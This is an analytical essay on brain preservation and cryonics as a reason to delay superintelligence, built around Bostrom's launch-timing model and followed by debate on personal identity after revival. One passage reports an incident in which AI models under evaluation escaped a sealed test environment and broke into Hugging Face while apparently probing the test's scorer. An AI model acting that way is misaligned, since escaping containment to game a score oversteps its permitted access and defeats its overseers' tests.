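# Cryonics and brain preservation as a reason not to hurry to AGI

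## The argument that preservation lowers the cost of waiting

Brain preservation means stabilising the brain of a dying or just-dead person so that revival might one day be possible. In cryonics, the best-known form, an organisation cools the body or the head to about −196 °C after legal death and keeps it there. Other methods fix the brain with chemicals. Nobody has revived a preserved human, and nobody could with present technology.

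Some people also cite preservation in reply to those who want to build superintelligence quickly. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, while artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches them. Some who favour speed argue that people are dying in the meantime. If preservation gave the dead some prospect of revival after a safe launch, they would lose less from a delay, and a risky launch would be harder to justify.

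### The personal case for speed

About 170,000 people die each day, or some 62 million a year, most of them from illness. Suppose a well-behaved superintelligence would cure disease and stop ageing soon after it arrived. Anyone who died in the year before would miss a very long life by a few months, and a policy that delayed its arrival by a year would deprive 62 million people of their chance at such a life.

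Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, gave the harshest version of the argument against delay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that was stopped from existing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that people living after powerful AI might with luck "live as long as they want". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the television programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so". Of the three, only Andreessen concludes that delaying AI costs lives, but his argument depends on the kind of benefits that Amodei and Hassabis say are possible.

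*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a calmer case for acceleration. The case rests largely on benefits to the billions of people now alive, such as faster medical progress and much greater prosperity, rather than on what may happen over the next billion years. This is close to what philosophers call the person-affecting view, on which what matters is the good of people who exist, not of people who might come to exist. If everyone who might ever live counts, extinction would forfeit so much that almost any delay is worth a little extra safety. On the person-affecting view, the loss from a catastrophe is at most the lives of the roughly eight billion people now living, all of whom will die anyway without some medical revolution.

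In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reverses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his timing model, launching is worthwhile despite very large risks under a wide range of assumptions.

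In a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader imagined that it would take fifty years to cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.1%, and said they would probably rather take the risk. At today's death rate, about three billion people would die during those fifty years, while launching AGI at once would kill 80 million in expectation (1% of eight billion). If the same fifty years cut the risk from 50% to 5%, waiting would be slightly better. Launching at once would kill four billion in expectation, compared with about 3.3 billion deaths from waiting and then taking the 5% risk. In both cases, nearly all the deaths from waiting are the three billion ordinary ones, which preservation is an attempt to reduce.

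### Zeleznikow-Johnston's reply

In August 2026, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston set out the reply at length in the essay "Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction". The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces him as a neuroscientist at Monash University in Australia. The Cryonics Society, which promotes cryonics, describes the essay as speculative commentary, not a research result. That description is fair, since the essay contains no model or new data. It is interesting for how much of the case for speed it accepts.

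Zeleznikow-Johnston grants that AI may transform medicine and that, if it does, the date matters enormously to those who would die just before it. But he also warns that the way AI is built may make it dangerous. Engineers train a modern AI system to score well on a measurable stand-in for what they want, rather than writing it rule by rule, and a system may score well without having the goals they intended. His example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for their skill at finding software flaws got out of a supposedly sealed environment and broke into the platform Hugging Face. He thinks they were looking for the answers to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its August 2026 report on the incident that the agents seemed mainly to be finding out how the test's scorer worked. On either account, the models broke in while pursuing a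 score, though nobody had asked them to. Zeleznikow-Johnston fears that a failure of this kind in a far more capable system could end in permanent loss of human control or in everyone's death.

His next premise is that people would take this gamble because many risks look acceptable when the alternative is certain death. Someone who could be sure of still being around in fifty years, or whenever superintelligence arrived, would have far less reason to bet on an early launch. This step is hard to fault, since the appeal of any gamble depends on what happens to those who decline it. To use Bostrom's comparison, a patient with a fatal illness may well accept an operation that kills half the people who undergo it. If the same patient could take a drug that might hold the illness in check until surgeons have improved, the operation would look much worse, even if the drug worked only some of the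 time.

The remaining premise is that preservation can be such a drug. Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that long-term memory and personality lie mainly in the pattern of connections between neurons, and that this pattern does not vanish when the heart stops. Neurons can fall silent under deep anaesthesia or severe cold without erasing the person, which is good evidence that a mind does not depend on unbroken electrical activity. Only research on preserved tissue can show whether the pattern also survives hours of dying, preservative chemicals and decades of storage. Zeleznikow-Johnston cites surveys, which the Cryonics Society also reports, in which neuroscientists gave a median 40% chance that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain and doctors gave a median 25% chance of eventual revival.

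Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that people who want to hurry towards superintelligence because they expect it to master biology can hardly dismiss reviving a preserved person as beyond any conceivable technology. He goes further and says that using AI to help upload a person from a well-preserved brain looks easier to him than using it to reverse ageing in a living body.

The appeal to superintelligence answers the worry that nobody will ever be clever enough to repair a preserved brain, but not the worry that the brain no longer contains the person. A superintelligence can invent tools, but it cannot recover information that decay or ice has destroyed. A living patient's brain is still intact enough to run a mind, and a preserved one may not be. The argument therefore depends mostly on the brain being "well-preserved".

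He also concedes that money and power are likelier motives than fear of dying for the people who set the pace at the leading companies, since they are middle-aged and have decades of ordinary life ahead of them. But he thinks the deaths still matter because they give those people a respectable reason to cite for hurrying. On this reading, preservation would remove a public justification for haste more than a private motive.

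### What happens to a preserved person

In a well-run cryonics case, a team waits near the dying patient. Once a doctor or nurse has pronounced death, the team cools the body with ice and restarts circulation by machine to limit the brain's decay. It then replaces the blood with antifreeze chemicals. As the temperature drops, tissue that has taken up enough of these chemicals turns glassy instead of forming ice, a process called vitrification. The team then places the body or head in a tank of liquid nitrogen, where chemical change practically stops. The tank needs no electricity, but staff must replace the nitrogen as it slowly boils off.

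In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians pump glutaraldehyde, a fixative that locks proteins in place, through the brain's blood vessels before they add the antifreeze and vitrify the brain. This preserves fine structure but ends biological function, so the brain cannot simply be warmed and restarted. Other methods keep a fixed brain in fluid without deep cold, which is one reason Andy McKenzie, in *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death* (2022), prefers "brain preservation" to "cryonics" as the general term. He also likes that it directs attention to how well the brain has been preserved.

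Revival might then happen in one of two ways. The first is repair, in which future doctors would undo the damage done by the original disease, dying and the preservation itself, and the patient would wake in a biological body. Clinics already thaw frozen embryos routinely, but an embryo is a small cluster of cells that stays viable when frozen, while a preserved brain would need repair at a scale too small for any surgeon to work at. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that molecular machines might do this, but the chemist Richard Smalley later disputed whether the machines Drexler had in mind are possible.

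The other way is emulation, often called uploading. Researchers would scan the preserved brain in enough detail to recover its connectome, the map of all the connections between its neurons, along with whatever else about the cells turns out to matter, and then run a model of that brain on a computer. A chemically fixed brain is better suited to emulation than to biological revival, because emulation requires only that the brain's structure be readable, not that the tissue come back to life. Scanning can't settle the philosophical dispute over whether the emulation would be the same person or merely someone with the same memories.

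### Earlier versions of the idea

Zeleznikow-Johnston does not claim to have originated the argument, and its core was already circulating by the early 2010s. In January 2010 Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, published *Normal Cryonics*, which told parents that if they could afford children, they could afford to sign them up for cryonics. In the comments on a follow-up post, "That Magical Click" (20 January 2010), readers discussed whether cryonics makes AI more or less dangerous. One reader claimed that people with cryonics contracts would want to hurry superintelligence along so that it arrived before they died. Yudkowsky replied that such people have less incentive to do fast and risky things. Another reader wrote that cryonics "reduces the pain of delay", and the first reader gave up the claim.

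Two worries from that exchange remain, however. The same reader thought that advertising cryonics means telling people about superintelligence while appealing to their wish to survive, and that it would draw into the field people whom governments or tycoons could easily bully. Another participant said that people who sign up gain a personal hope of living in the world after superintelligence, and so may become keener for someone to build it. Both worries are guesses about psychology, and no one in the discussion offered data. The second is still worth keeping in mind, because a person in storage needs the technology to arrive eventually, so preservation gives them a reason to be patient but not to oppose superintelligence permanently.

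The argument took roughly its present form in 2023, in a comment on "Wizards and prophets of AI", a draft that Jason Crawford had posted on LessWrong. Crawford had urged readers to proceed, but cautiously, and reminded them that everyone will die unless somebody cures ageing. The commenter objected that people were considering only two options, releasing AGI at high risk or waiting until it is safe while everyone now alive dies, and proposed a third, which was to wait and do our best to preserve everyone in the meantime. Even someone who cares only about some people now alive might then prefer to wait, if cryonics is at least as likely to succeed as the hurried launch.

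Another reader replied that nobody knows whether current cryonics works, and that it might be no easier to perfect than a cure for ageing. The commenter responded that scientists could first simulate the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, to learn what kind of information a preserved brain has to retain, and then check whether existing methods retain it. This research could improve the evidence before anyone revives a human being. Zeleznikow-Johnston similarly hopes that researchers will decode a memory from a preserved brain, and upload a fly and then a mouse.

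### What the hedge covers

Preservation insures only against dying while the world waits for AGI, not against an AI catastrophe. If a superintelligence killed everyone, no staff would be left to refill the tanks, even if it did not destroy the tanks directly, and the people in storage would be lost too. They therefore have as much at stake in a safe launch as the living do. Preservation is an argument for caution and not merely a consolation, because it improves people's prospects if the world waits but does not help them if a hurried launch ends in catastrophe.

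Preservation would not remove all the harms of waiting. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of social order could wreck the storage sites, and the cumulative chance of such an event grows with every year of delay. Some deaths leave too little of the brain to preserve, and advanced dementia destroys much of it while the patient is still alive. People also keep falling ill and growing old while they wait. One advocate of faster AI argues that a cure for ageing would therefore be far better than working cryonics, because it would spare people the decline as well as the death. The same advocate doubts that anyone could persuade the whole world to sign up for cryonics, and would rather support both cryonics and acceleration. That position is coherent, but it leaves open how much risk of catastrophe to accept for the sake of speed, and the answer still depends on what happens to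 those who die in the meantime. Medical treatments that slow ageing, if developed without superintelligence, would also reduce the harm from delay, and people would probably accept them more readily than cryonics.

The argument holds only if preservation works, meaning that a brain stored under realistic conditions keeps what makes the person who they are, the storage lasts, and somebody is later able and willing to carry out the revival.

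The number of lives saved also depends on how many people are preserved. If everyone who died were preserved and one in four were revived, a year's delay would result in about 46 million permanent deaths instead of 62 million. If only one in a hundred were preserved, with the same odds of revival, preservation would save about 155,000 lives over the year, fewer than the number of people who die in a single day.

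The argument also depends on people valuing preservation. Someone who thinks an emulation would be a different person, or who dreads waking alone in an unfamiliar century, gains little from being preserved and may still prefer the risk of hurrying to AGI.

Preservation must also change decisions about when to launch a superintelligence. Few people have a say in those decisions, and if Zeleznikow-Johnston is right about what motivates them, better prospects for the dying would influence them mostly through voters and regulators who no longer accepted the daily death toll as a reason to hurry.

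## Adding preservation to a model of when to launch superintelligence

To estimate how much preservation could reduce the harm of waiting, we first need to know how large that harm is. Bostrom's working paper gives a formula for it that weighs deaths during a delay against the safety gained. The formula doesn't include preservation, but changing one term would add it.

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and leaves aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds and the chance that we live in a simulation. His results therefore describe what would be best for existing people, and he does not claim that it would also be best overall.

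### The simple bet

The paper starts by comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes the average person would live another 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average.

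If a launch has probability x of killing everyone at once, launching gives the average person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years of life, compared with 40 without a launch. Launching is better whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This result comes almost entirely from the assumption that people would have an average of 1,400 years left to live after the launch. If they had 60 years left, instead of the 40 they would have without superintelligence, the tolerable risk would be 33%. Keeping the 1,400 years but making life after the launch twice as good only raises the tolerable risk from 97.1% to 98.6%.

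Preservation makes never launching a better option. Suppose preserved people had a chance s′ of being revived even without superintelligence, and would then also live for 1,400 years. Never launching would be worth 40 + 1,400s′ years, so the tolerable risk would fall by s′. A 25% chance of revival would lower it from 97% to 72%. Even a 5% chance would add 70 expected years, more than the 40 years of ordinary life the average person has left.

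A large s′ is hard to defend, however, because most hopes of revival depend on the kind of technology that superintelligence is supposed to supply. The case is stronger that preservation could help people who would otherwise die shortly before a safe launch, but the simple bet leaves them out because it doesn't include the option of launching later.

### The timing model

Bostrom next lets the launch happen t years from now and assumes that safety research makes it less dangerous in the meantime. The average person's expected remaining years of life are then

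E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

where

- m₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch, meaning the yearly rate at which people die, which he sets at 1/40 or 2.5%;
- m₁ is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%;
- p₀ is the catastrophe risk if the launch happened today;
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so progress of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.

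The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow if it does.

Each further year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die who would have lived to see it. The gain and the loss balance at

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

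and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best course is to launch at once. Put another way, the time to launch is when the catastrophe risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). With safety progress of 10% a year, that level is about 19%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best launch time for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. With 10% progress a year, it is best to launch immediately if the starting risk is 5%, wait 9.4 years if it is 50%, and wait only 15.9 years if it is 99%. Faster progress shortens the wait because the work is done sooner. At 50% a year, the best wait for a starting risk of 50% is 3.9 years. Very slow progress can also shorten the wait. At 1% a year and the same starting risk, it is best to launch immediately, since people would die faster than the launch became safer.

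Other writers had already reached similar conclusions. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks, which worried Binder.

Bostrom assumes for simplicity that 2.5% of people die every year, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. At that rate, about 200 million of today's eight billion people would die in the first year. The true figure is about 62 million, or 0.8%, because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many of the deaths early. At 0.8%, immediate launch is best only if the catastrophe risk is below about 6%, rather than 19%. This correction changes the result more than most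 plausible values for preservation do. The calculations below still use 2.5% so that their results can be compared with Bostrom's.

### Counting people in storage

In Bostrom's formula, people who die before the launch get nothing from it. The following extension, which is this report's own and does not appear in his paper, gives them a rescue probability, s. This is the chance that someone who dies before the launch goes into storage and later comes back to life, given that the launch goes well. By the time of the launch, a fraction 1 − e^(−m₀t) of today's people have died, so the formula becomes

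E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + [e^(−m₀t) + s(1 − e^(−m₀t))] (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The model gives revived people the same 1,400 years of life as everyone else. It multiplies those years by the chance that the launch goes well, since a catastrophe would kill preserved people too.

Immediate launch is now best only if p₀ is below

(m₀(1 − s) − m₁)/(m₀(1 − s) + r)

This is Bostrom's condition with a lower death rate. If a quarter of the dead come back, only three quarters of deaths are losses that an earlier launch could have prevented. The best waiting time no longer has a neat formula, but a computer can find it easily. With safety progress of 10% a year, the results are:

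| Rescue probability (s) | Immediate launch is best only if the risk is below | Best wait if the risk today is 50% | Catastrophe risk at that launch date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 9 years | 19% |
| 25% | 14.5% | 12 years | 13.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 17 years | 8% |
| 90% | 1.7% | 41 years | 0.6% |

Preservation therefore lengthens the best wait, as its advocates claim, but very unevenly. Raising s from zero to 25% adds three years, while raising it from 50% to 90% adds 24. At s = 90%, about 7% of today's people would permanently lose their place in the future during a fifty-year wait, the same share as during a three-year wait without preservation. A modest hope of revival justifies only a modest delay, and preservation would have to work for nearly everyone to justify a delay of several decades.

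At s = 100%, without discounting, waiting is always better, even if the launch is already perfectly safe, because people would gain some extra years of ordinary life beforehand and lose nothing by dying in the meantime. This is a reason to distrust the formula at that extreme, since it treats storage as harmless and a year of life now as equal to a year of life after the launch. Later sections discuss laboratory experiments and expert surveys relevant to choosing a reasonable value of s.

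The speed of safety research matters as much as s. Suppose the risk today is 50% and half of those who die would come back. If safety improves by 50% a year, preservation lengthens the best wait only from 3.9 to 5 years, because little risk remains to be removed after that. If safety improves by 5% a year, the best wait goes from about 9 to 25 years. Preservation is most useful when safety research is slow but steady, because a long delay would then make the launch much safer, but without preservation a great many people would be permanently lost during it.

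In Bostrom's original model, the risk at which it is best to launch stays the same throughout the wait. With preservation, it falls over time, because a growing share of the people with something at stake are in storage and have nothing to gain from haste. Suppose s is 50%, and a government plans today to launch in 17 years, when the risk will have fallen to 8%. If its successors consider only the people still living, they will prefer to launch about two years earlier, when the risk reaches 10%. At s = 90%, they would launch about nine years early. The people in storage would therefore need someone to represent them when the date was set.

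The formula is sure to have a single best launch date only if r is greater than m₀, meaning that the risk falls faster than people die. For the population as a whole, that requires safety progress of more than about 2.5% a year. For an old person, the condition may well fail. Suppose someone expects to live for five more years, thinks preservation has a 50% chance of working, and faces a launch that would have a 50% chance of catastrophe today, though that risk falls by 10% a year. Launching within the year gives this person about 701 expected years of life, launching in ten years gives 660, and launching in fifty years gives about 703. If they are going to die before the launch anyway, they would rather stay in storage until the technology is very safe. Such a person could reasonably support either launching very soon or waiting for decades, and a small change in their confidence in preservation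 would change which they prefer.

### Society and the person who has signed up

The s in the formula is an average over everyone who dies, including people who never arrange to be preserved. If 1% of people who die are preserved, and preservation succeeds for 25% of them, s is 0.25%. Expected years of life add up across people, so this average is enough for the calculation.

An s of 0.25% hardly changes the results. The risk below which immediate launch is best falls from 18.63% to 18.59%, and the best wait at a starting risk of 50% grows by about nine days. Lengthening that wait by a year at the same 25% success rate would require preserving about 37% of people when they die. Actual uptake is far below 1%, as the record of the cryonics organisations shows.

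For someone who has signed up, s is 25%, and the best wait is 12.4 years, about three years longer than the 9.4 years that is best for someone who has not. Their interests differ, but only slightly. Someone who has signed up can expect about 969 more years of life if the launch comes after 9.4 years and 979 if it comes after 12.4, a gain of about 1%. Signing up adds much more, about 60 expected years even if the launch date does not change.

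So on these assumptions, the case for arranging one's own preservation is much stronger than the case for expecting it to change one's politics. Someone who has signed up and thinks the world should wait twelve years has little personal reason to argue with someone who thinks it should wait nine. Both have a strong reason to oppose launching today at a 50% risk, which would give either of them only 700 expected years.

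Preservation could make more difference for the old and the sick, who have the most to lose from a delay and would be the first to use preservation. Bostrom points out that people close to death should prefer an earlier launch than healthy young people do, because they cannot wait for better odds. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier date. For someone with five years to live, immediate launch is best in his model at any catastrophe risk below about 65%, assuming safety progress of 10% a year. A rescue probability of 50% lowers that threshold to at most 48%.

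### Discounting

All the figures so far value a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about a benefit the later it comes, which economists call pure time preference. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a good launch are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without one are worth about 18. With these values, the tolerable risk in the simple bet falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people giving full weight to centuries of life that they may find hard to imagine.

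In the timing model, when the starting risk is 50%, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Discounting reduces the value of a successful launch more than it reduces the weight given to dying soon, so there is less reason to rush. The effect can reverse if life after the launch is also much better than life now, because impatient people then want the improvement sooner.

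Bostrom does not model preservation, but he does consider a case that is similar in one respect, in which people nearly stop dying before the launch. He uses a more elaborate model for this, in which safety research speeds up once AGI-capable systems exist and researchers can study them directly. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for another five years, and 2% a year after that. He also assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as before, that each additional year is worth a little less to someone who already has many, and that people discount the future at 3%. Under these conditions the best pause usually lasts months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

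He then lets mortality fall to 1/1,400 a year as soon as AGI-capable systems exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results in two tables, at discount rates of 3% and 1.5%. If AGI is ten years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the risk today is 50%, the best pause rises only from 1.3 to 1.5 years at the 3% rate. At 1.5% it is 6.3 years. If AGI-capable systems are available immediately and later safety gains are slow, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 at the 3% rate, and to 14.9 at 1.5%. With a starting risk of 80% in the same scenario, it rises from 6.3 years to 18 at the 3% rate, and to 33.8 at 1.5%.

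Bostrom describes the increase at 3% as not dramatic. That is fair when AGI is some way off, but less so for an immediate and very risky launch, where the best pause nearly triples in length. The figures for 1.5% overstate the effect of lower mortality alone, because the table he starts from uses the 3% rate.

In the extended formula, a death rate of 1/1,400 initially corresponds to a rescue probability of about 97%. Even near-perfect preservation might therefore add only a few years to a pause if most of the useful safety work happens soon after AGI arrives. This weakens the case for preservation as a reason to wait, but the first table doesn't show it because it uses constant 10% progress.

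But preservation differs somewhat from lower mortality, because a person in storage does not experience the delay, while people kept alive by lower mortality live through it. In Bostrom's model, they spend that time in a world half as good as the one they could have, and they value the better world less the longer they have to wait for it.

It is doubtful whether years in storage should be discounted, because pure time preference reflects people's dislike of waiting, and people in storage would not experience a wait. To someone who dies at 80 and is revived a century later, revival would seem to follow immediately, as waking does after a general anaesthetic. On this view, discounting should stop at death and resume at revival. The alternative is to discount by calendar date, so that an event in 2126 counts for less than one in 2076 regardless of who experiences it or how long it seemed to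 take. A person deciding today whether to sign up for preservation may feel this way about distant dates, and the mathematics does not rule this out.

The choice makes a large difference when s is high. The table below shows the best wait for a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, assuming life after the launch is longer but no better than now. The last column replaces discounting with the assumption that storage fails for 1% of preserved people each year.

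| Rescue probability (s) | 3% discount rate, years in storage included | 3% discount rate, years in storage left out | No discounting, 1% of those in storage lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 years | 11 years | 9 years |
| 25% | 13 years | 15 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 15 years | 20 years | 16 years |
| 90% | 17 years | 52 years | 23 years |

If the discount rate applies in storage, preservation never adds more than about six years, even when it succeeds for nine people in ten, but it can add decades if the rate doesn't apply there. Not discounting the years in storage seems closer to what a time preference is supposed to represent. A long stay in storage also has practical dangers, but a discount rate is a poor way to account for them.

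### Storage that does not last

Those dangers can enter the formula directly. Suppose that each year a fraction λ of the people in storage are lost for good, through bankruptcy, neglect, war or anything else. The term s(1 − e^(−m₀t)) then becomes

s × m₀/(m₀ − λ) × (e^(−λt) − e^(−m₀t))

because someone who dies early in the wait has to survive in storage for longer than someone who dies just before the launch. The 1% in the table is only an illustration, and the actual history of storage failures belongs to the section on the cryonics organisations.

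At a 1% yearly loss, about a third of the people stored at the start would be gone after forty years. This loss barely changes the best wait when s is low, because the wait is already short. At s = 25%, it falls from 12.4 years to 12, while at s = 90%, it falls from 41 years to 23. A long delay needs both preservation that works for almost everyone and storage that loses almost no one, so improving only one would achieve much less than the first table suggests.

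Losses of this kind do not change the level of risk below which an immediate launch is best, because people alive today are not yet in storage. Reliable storage mainly affects how long people should delay once they have decided to.

The formula treats these losses as independent of the launch and of each other, and it leaves out the deaths that a war or a collapse of order would cause among the living.

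### Bostrom's view of cryonics, and an objection to his model

*Optimal timing for superintelligence* does not mention cryonics, but a reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper pointed out that its reasoning works just as well as an argument for cryonics if the chance that AI kills everyone is replaced with the chance that cryonics fails. Someone willing to accept a very high risk of death for a small chance of living 1,400 years should be glad to accept a high risk that preservation won't work, especially since a failed preservation kills nobody.

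Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the optimal timeline for existing people, and that progress in longevity medicine would be better still. He thought there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that the technology for cryonics had been good enough for decades. But he called the social obstacles "formidable", noted that uptake was negligible, and thought the break in a person's social life made cryonics less attractive. He thought people would take up treatments for ageing more readily, though technical progress on them had been slow. If people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, he wrote, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

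He therefore accepts the central claim of the argument for preservation and disagrees with its advocates mainly about whether enough people would ever use it. The uptake figures above support him, because at 1% uptake preservation makes no difference to the best launch date for society, however well it works.

DaystarEld, another participant in the discussion, complained that the paper doesn't estimate how likely life extension is without superintelligence. The complaint is justified, because Bostrom tests in detail what happens if safety research goes faster or slower but treats a fall in mortality only as a side case, even though he says it could delay the best launch date considerably. A reader who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of effective anti-ageing treatments within twenty years, or who has some confidence in cryonics, cannot read the best launch date off any of his tables.

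A more basic objection is that the model approves gambles it should reject. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A critic on LessWrong argued from this that if it is acceptable to risk a 97% chance that everyone dies for a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years, then it should be equally acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live that long. The expected years of life are the same. Almost everyone would find the second choice monstrous, and the critic argued that the first is if anything worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to carry on.

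Bostrom answered that the simple bet shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that his later models account for people's reluctance to gamble with the life they already have. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers were the same. A deal that kills some and spares others also produces great inequality, which many people object to in itself.

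Those distinctions are reasonable, but they don't fully answer the objection, because launching is also optimal in the timing model at risks that most people would consider appalling. If the risk starts at 50% and safety progress is 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when there is still a 32% chance of killing everyone. Adding up expected years of life produces such results whenever the possible gain is large enough, since 1,400 years for one person add up to more than 40 years for each of thirty others.

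Some critics reject the starting point. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that, by the same analysis, earlier generations should have staked everything on a remote chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out as a result. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy, and that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth. He thinks the view may deserve some weight alongside other moral views, and that its implications are therefore worth knowing.

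Preservation weakens the objection but does not remove it. At s = 25% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best launch date for existing people still carries a 13.5% chance of killing everyone, or about a billion expected deaths if eight billion people are alive. Without preservation, the chance is 19% and the expected toll is about 1.5 billion. Anyone who thinks it wrong to take a 19% risk is unlikely to accept one of 13.5%, and has reasons for waiting that do not depend on cryonics.

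## Whether revival would be as good for a person as not dying

The extended timing model gives a revived person the same 1,400 years as someone who never died and counts each of those years at full value. That assumption fails if the person who wakes is not the person who died. Even if they are the same person, those years could be worth less to someone who has lost everyone they knew or woken among people who mean them harm.

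### Whether the person who wakes is the one who died

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether an emulation would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person. An emulation with no experiences would be worth nothing to the person hoping to wake up as one.

Some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers supports functionalism with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with circuits that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The patient behaves as before and still reports ordinary experiences. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that the experiences continue than that they disappear. If they vanished suddenly, replacing a single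 neuron would have ended them, which is a large effect for such a small change. If they faded gradually, a conscious patient would be badly wrong about their own mind while insisting that nothing had changed.

The argument assumes that circuits can copy everything relevant that neurons do, and that the copy is perfect. An emulation reconstructed from a damaged brain would be a much rougher copy.

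Even if a revived person were conscious, that would not settle whether they were the same person who died. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has the same kinds of experience as he does. If someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would be little comfort to him.

According to psychological theories, a person survives if someone later has memories, intentions and a character that derive from theirs in the right way. On these theories, either a repaired patient or an emulation can be the original person if the brain kept enough information. In *Cryonics* (2021), Francesca Minerva accordingly says that success would require bringing back a significant portion of the person's memories and psychological characteristics, as well as a working body.

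According to biological theories, a person survives only if their brain or body does. A repaired patient might therefore survive, but an emulation would be a new person, however accurate. Someone who holds a biological theory has reason to prefer vitrification without fixative, even if it keeps less detail, because a chemically fixed brain is suited mainly to emulation.

The forum post *You Only Live Twice* suggests getting round this by having future technicians put a brain's atoms back in their old places after reading the information off it. That would satisfy someone who thinks survival depends on keeping the same atoms. But living bodies replace their atoms all the time, and most biological theorists think survival depends on the organism continuing to exist, which taking it apart would seem to end.

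It is also unclear whether an organism can persist through decades at −196 °C. Adam Buben and Patrick Stokes discuss this in *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death* (2024), on the Blog of the APA. If death is irreversible by definition, anyone whom doctors later revive was never dead, so whether a body in storage is dead today depends on what technology people invent later. Buben and Stokes find that absurd, since being dead seems to be a fact about the body itself. They mention the philosopher David Hershenov's alternative of dropping irreversibility from the definition and accepting that a dead person could come back to life. They also admit that in practice they would choose survival, whatever the metaphysics. That seems right, because the word we use for someone in storage makes no difference to how good their life would be after revival.

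### The duplication case

Suppose a clinic scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts an emulation. Chalmers calls the man who walks out of the clinic BioDave and the emulation DigiDave. BioDave seems to be Dave, with a right to Dave's house and friends, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while the original brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave. A preserved person who hopes for emulation faces the same difficulty, because the scan would probably destroy the brain by cutting it into thin layers.

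One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. Dave would then survive as BioDave, the biological original, if BioDave still exists, and otherwise as DigiDave, the digital copy. The trouble is that whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happened to somebody else's body.

Derek Parfit's work offers a better reply, which Ralph Stefan Weir's *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) explains with a case of two uploads. Suppose a technician transfers your psychological states to one computer, and that this is as good for you as ordinary survival. Now suppose the technician also transfers them to a second computer. The two uploads are not identical to each other, so they cannot both be you, and neither has the better claim. Strictly speaking, you have not survived. Yet it would be absurd for the second upload to deprive you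 of everything the first one gave you. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological continuity rather than identity, and two people can both be psychologically continuous with you.

On this view, DigiDave might not be Dave, but his existence could still give Dave nearly everything that matters in survival. The reply works only if no deeper fact, such as having an indivisible soul, makes someone the person they are. People who believe in such a fact will want to know which upload has it, and they can't find that out from a brain scan.

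Parfit's view also makes survival less important, because a person has no fixed self to preserve, only degrees of continuity. Weir stresses that people should therefore care less about their own future, and less still as continuity decreases. He presents this as a dilemma for people who want to become machines, because the theory under which they could do so also removes much of their reason to want it.

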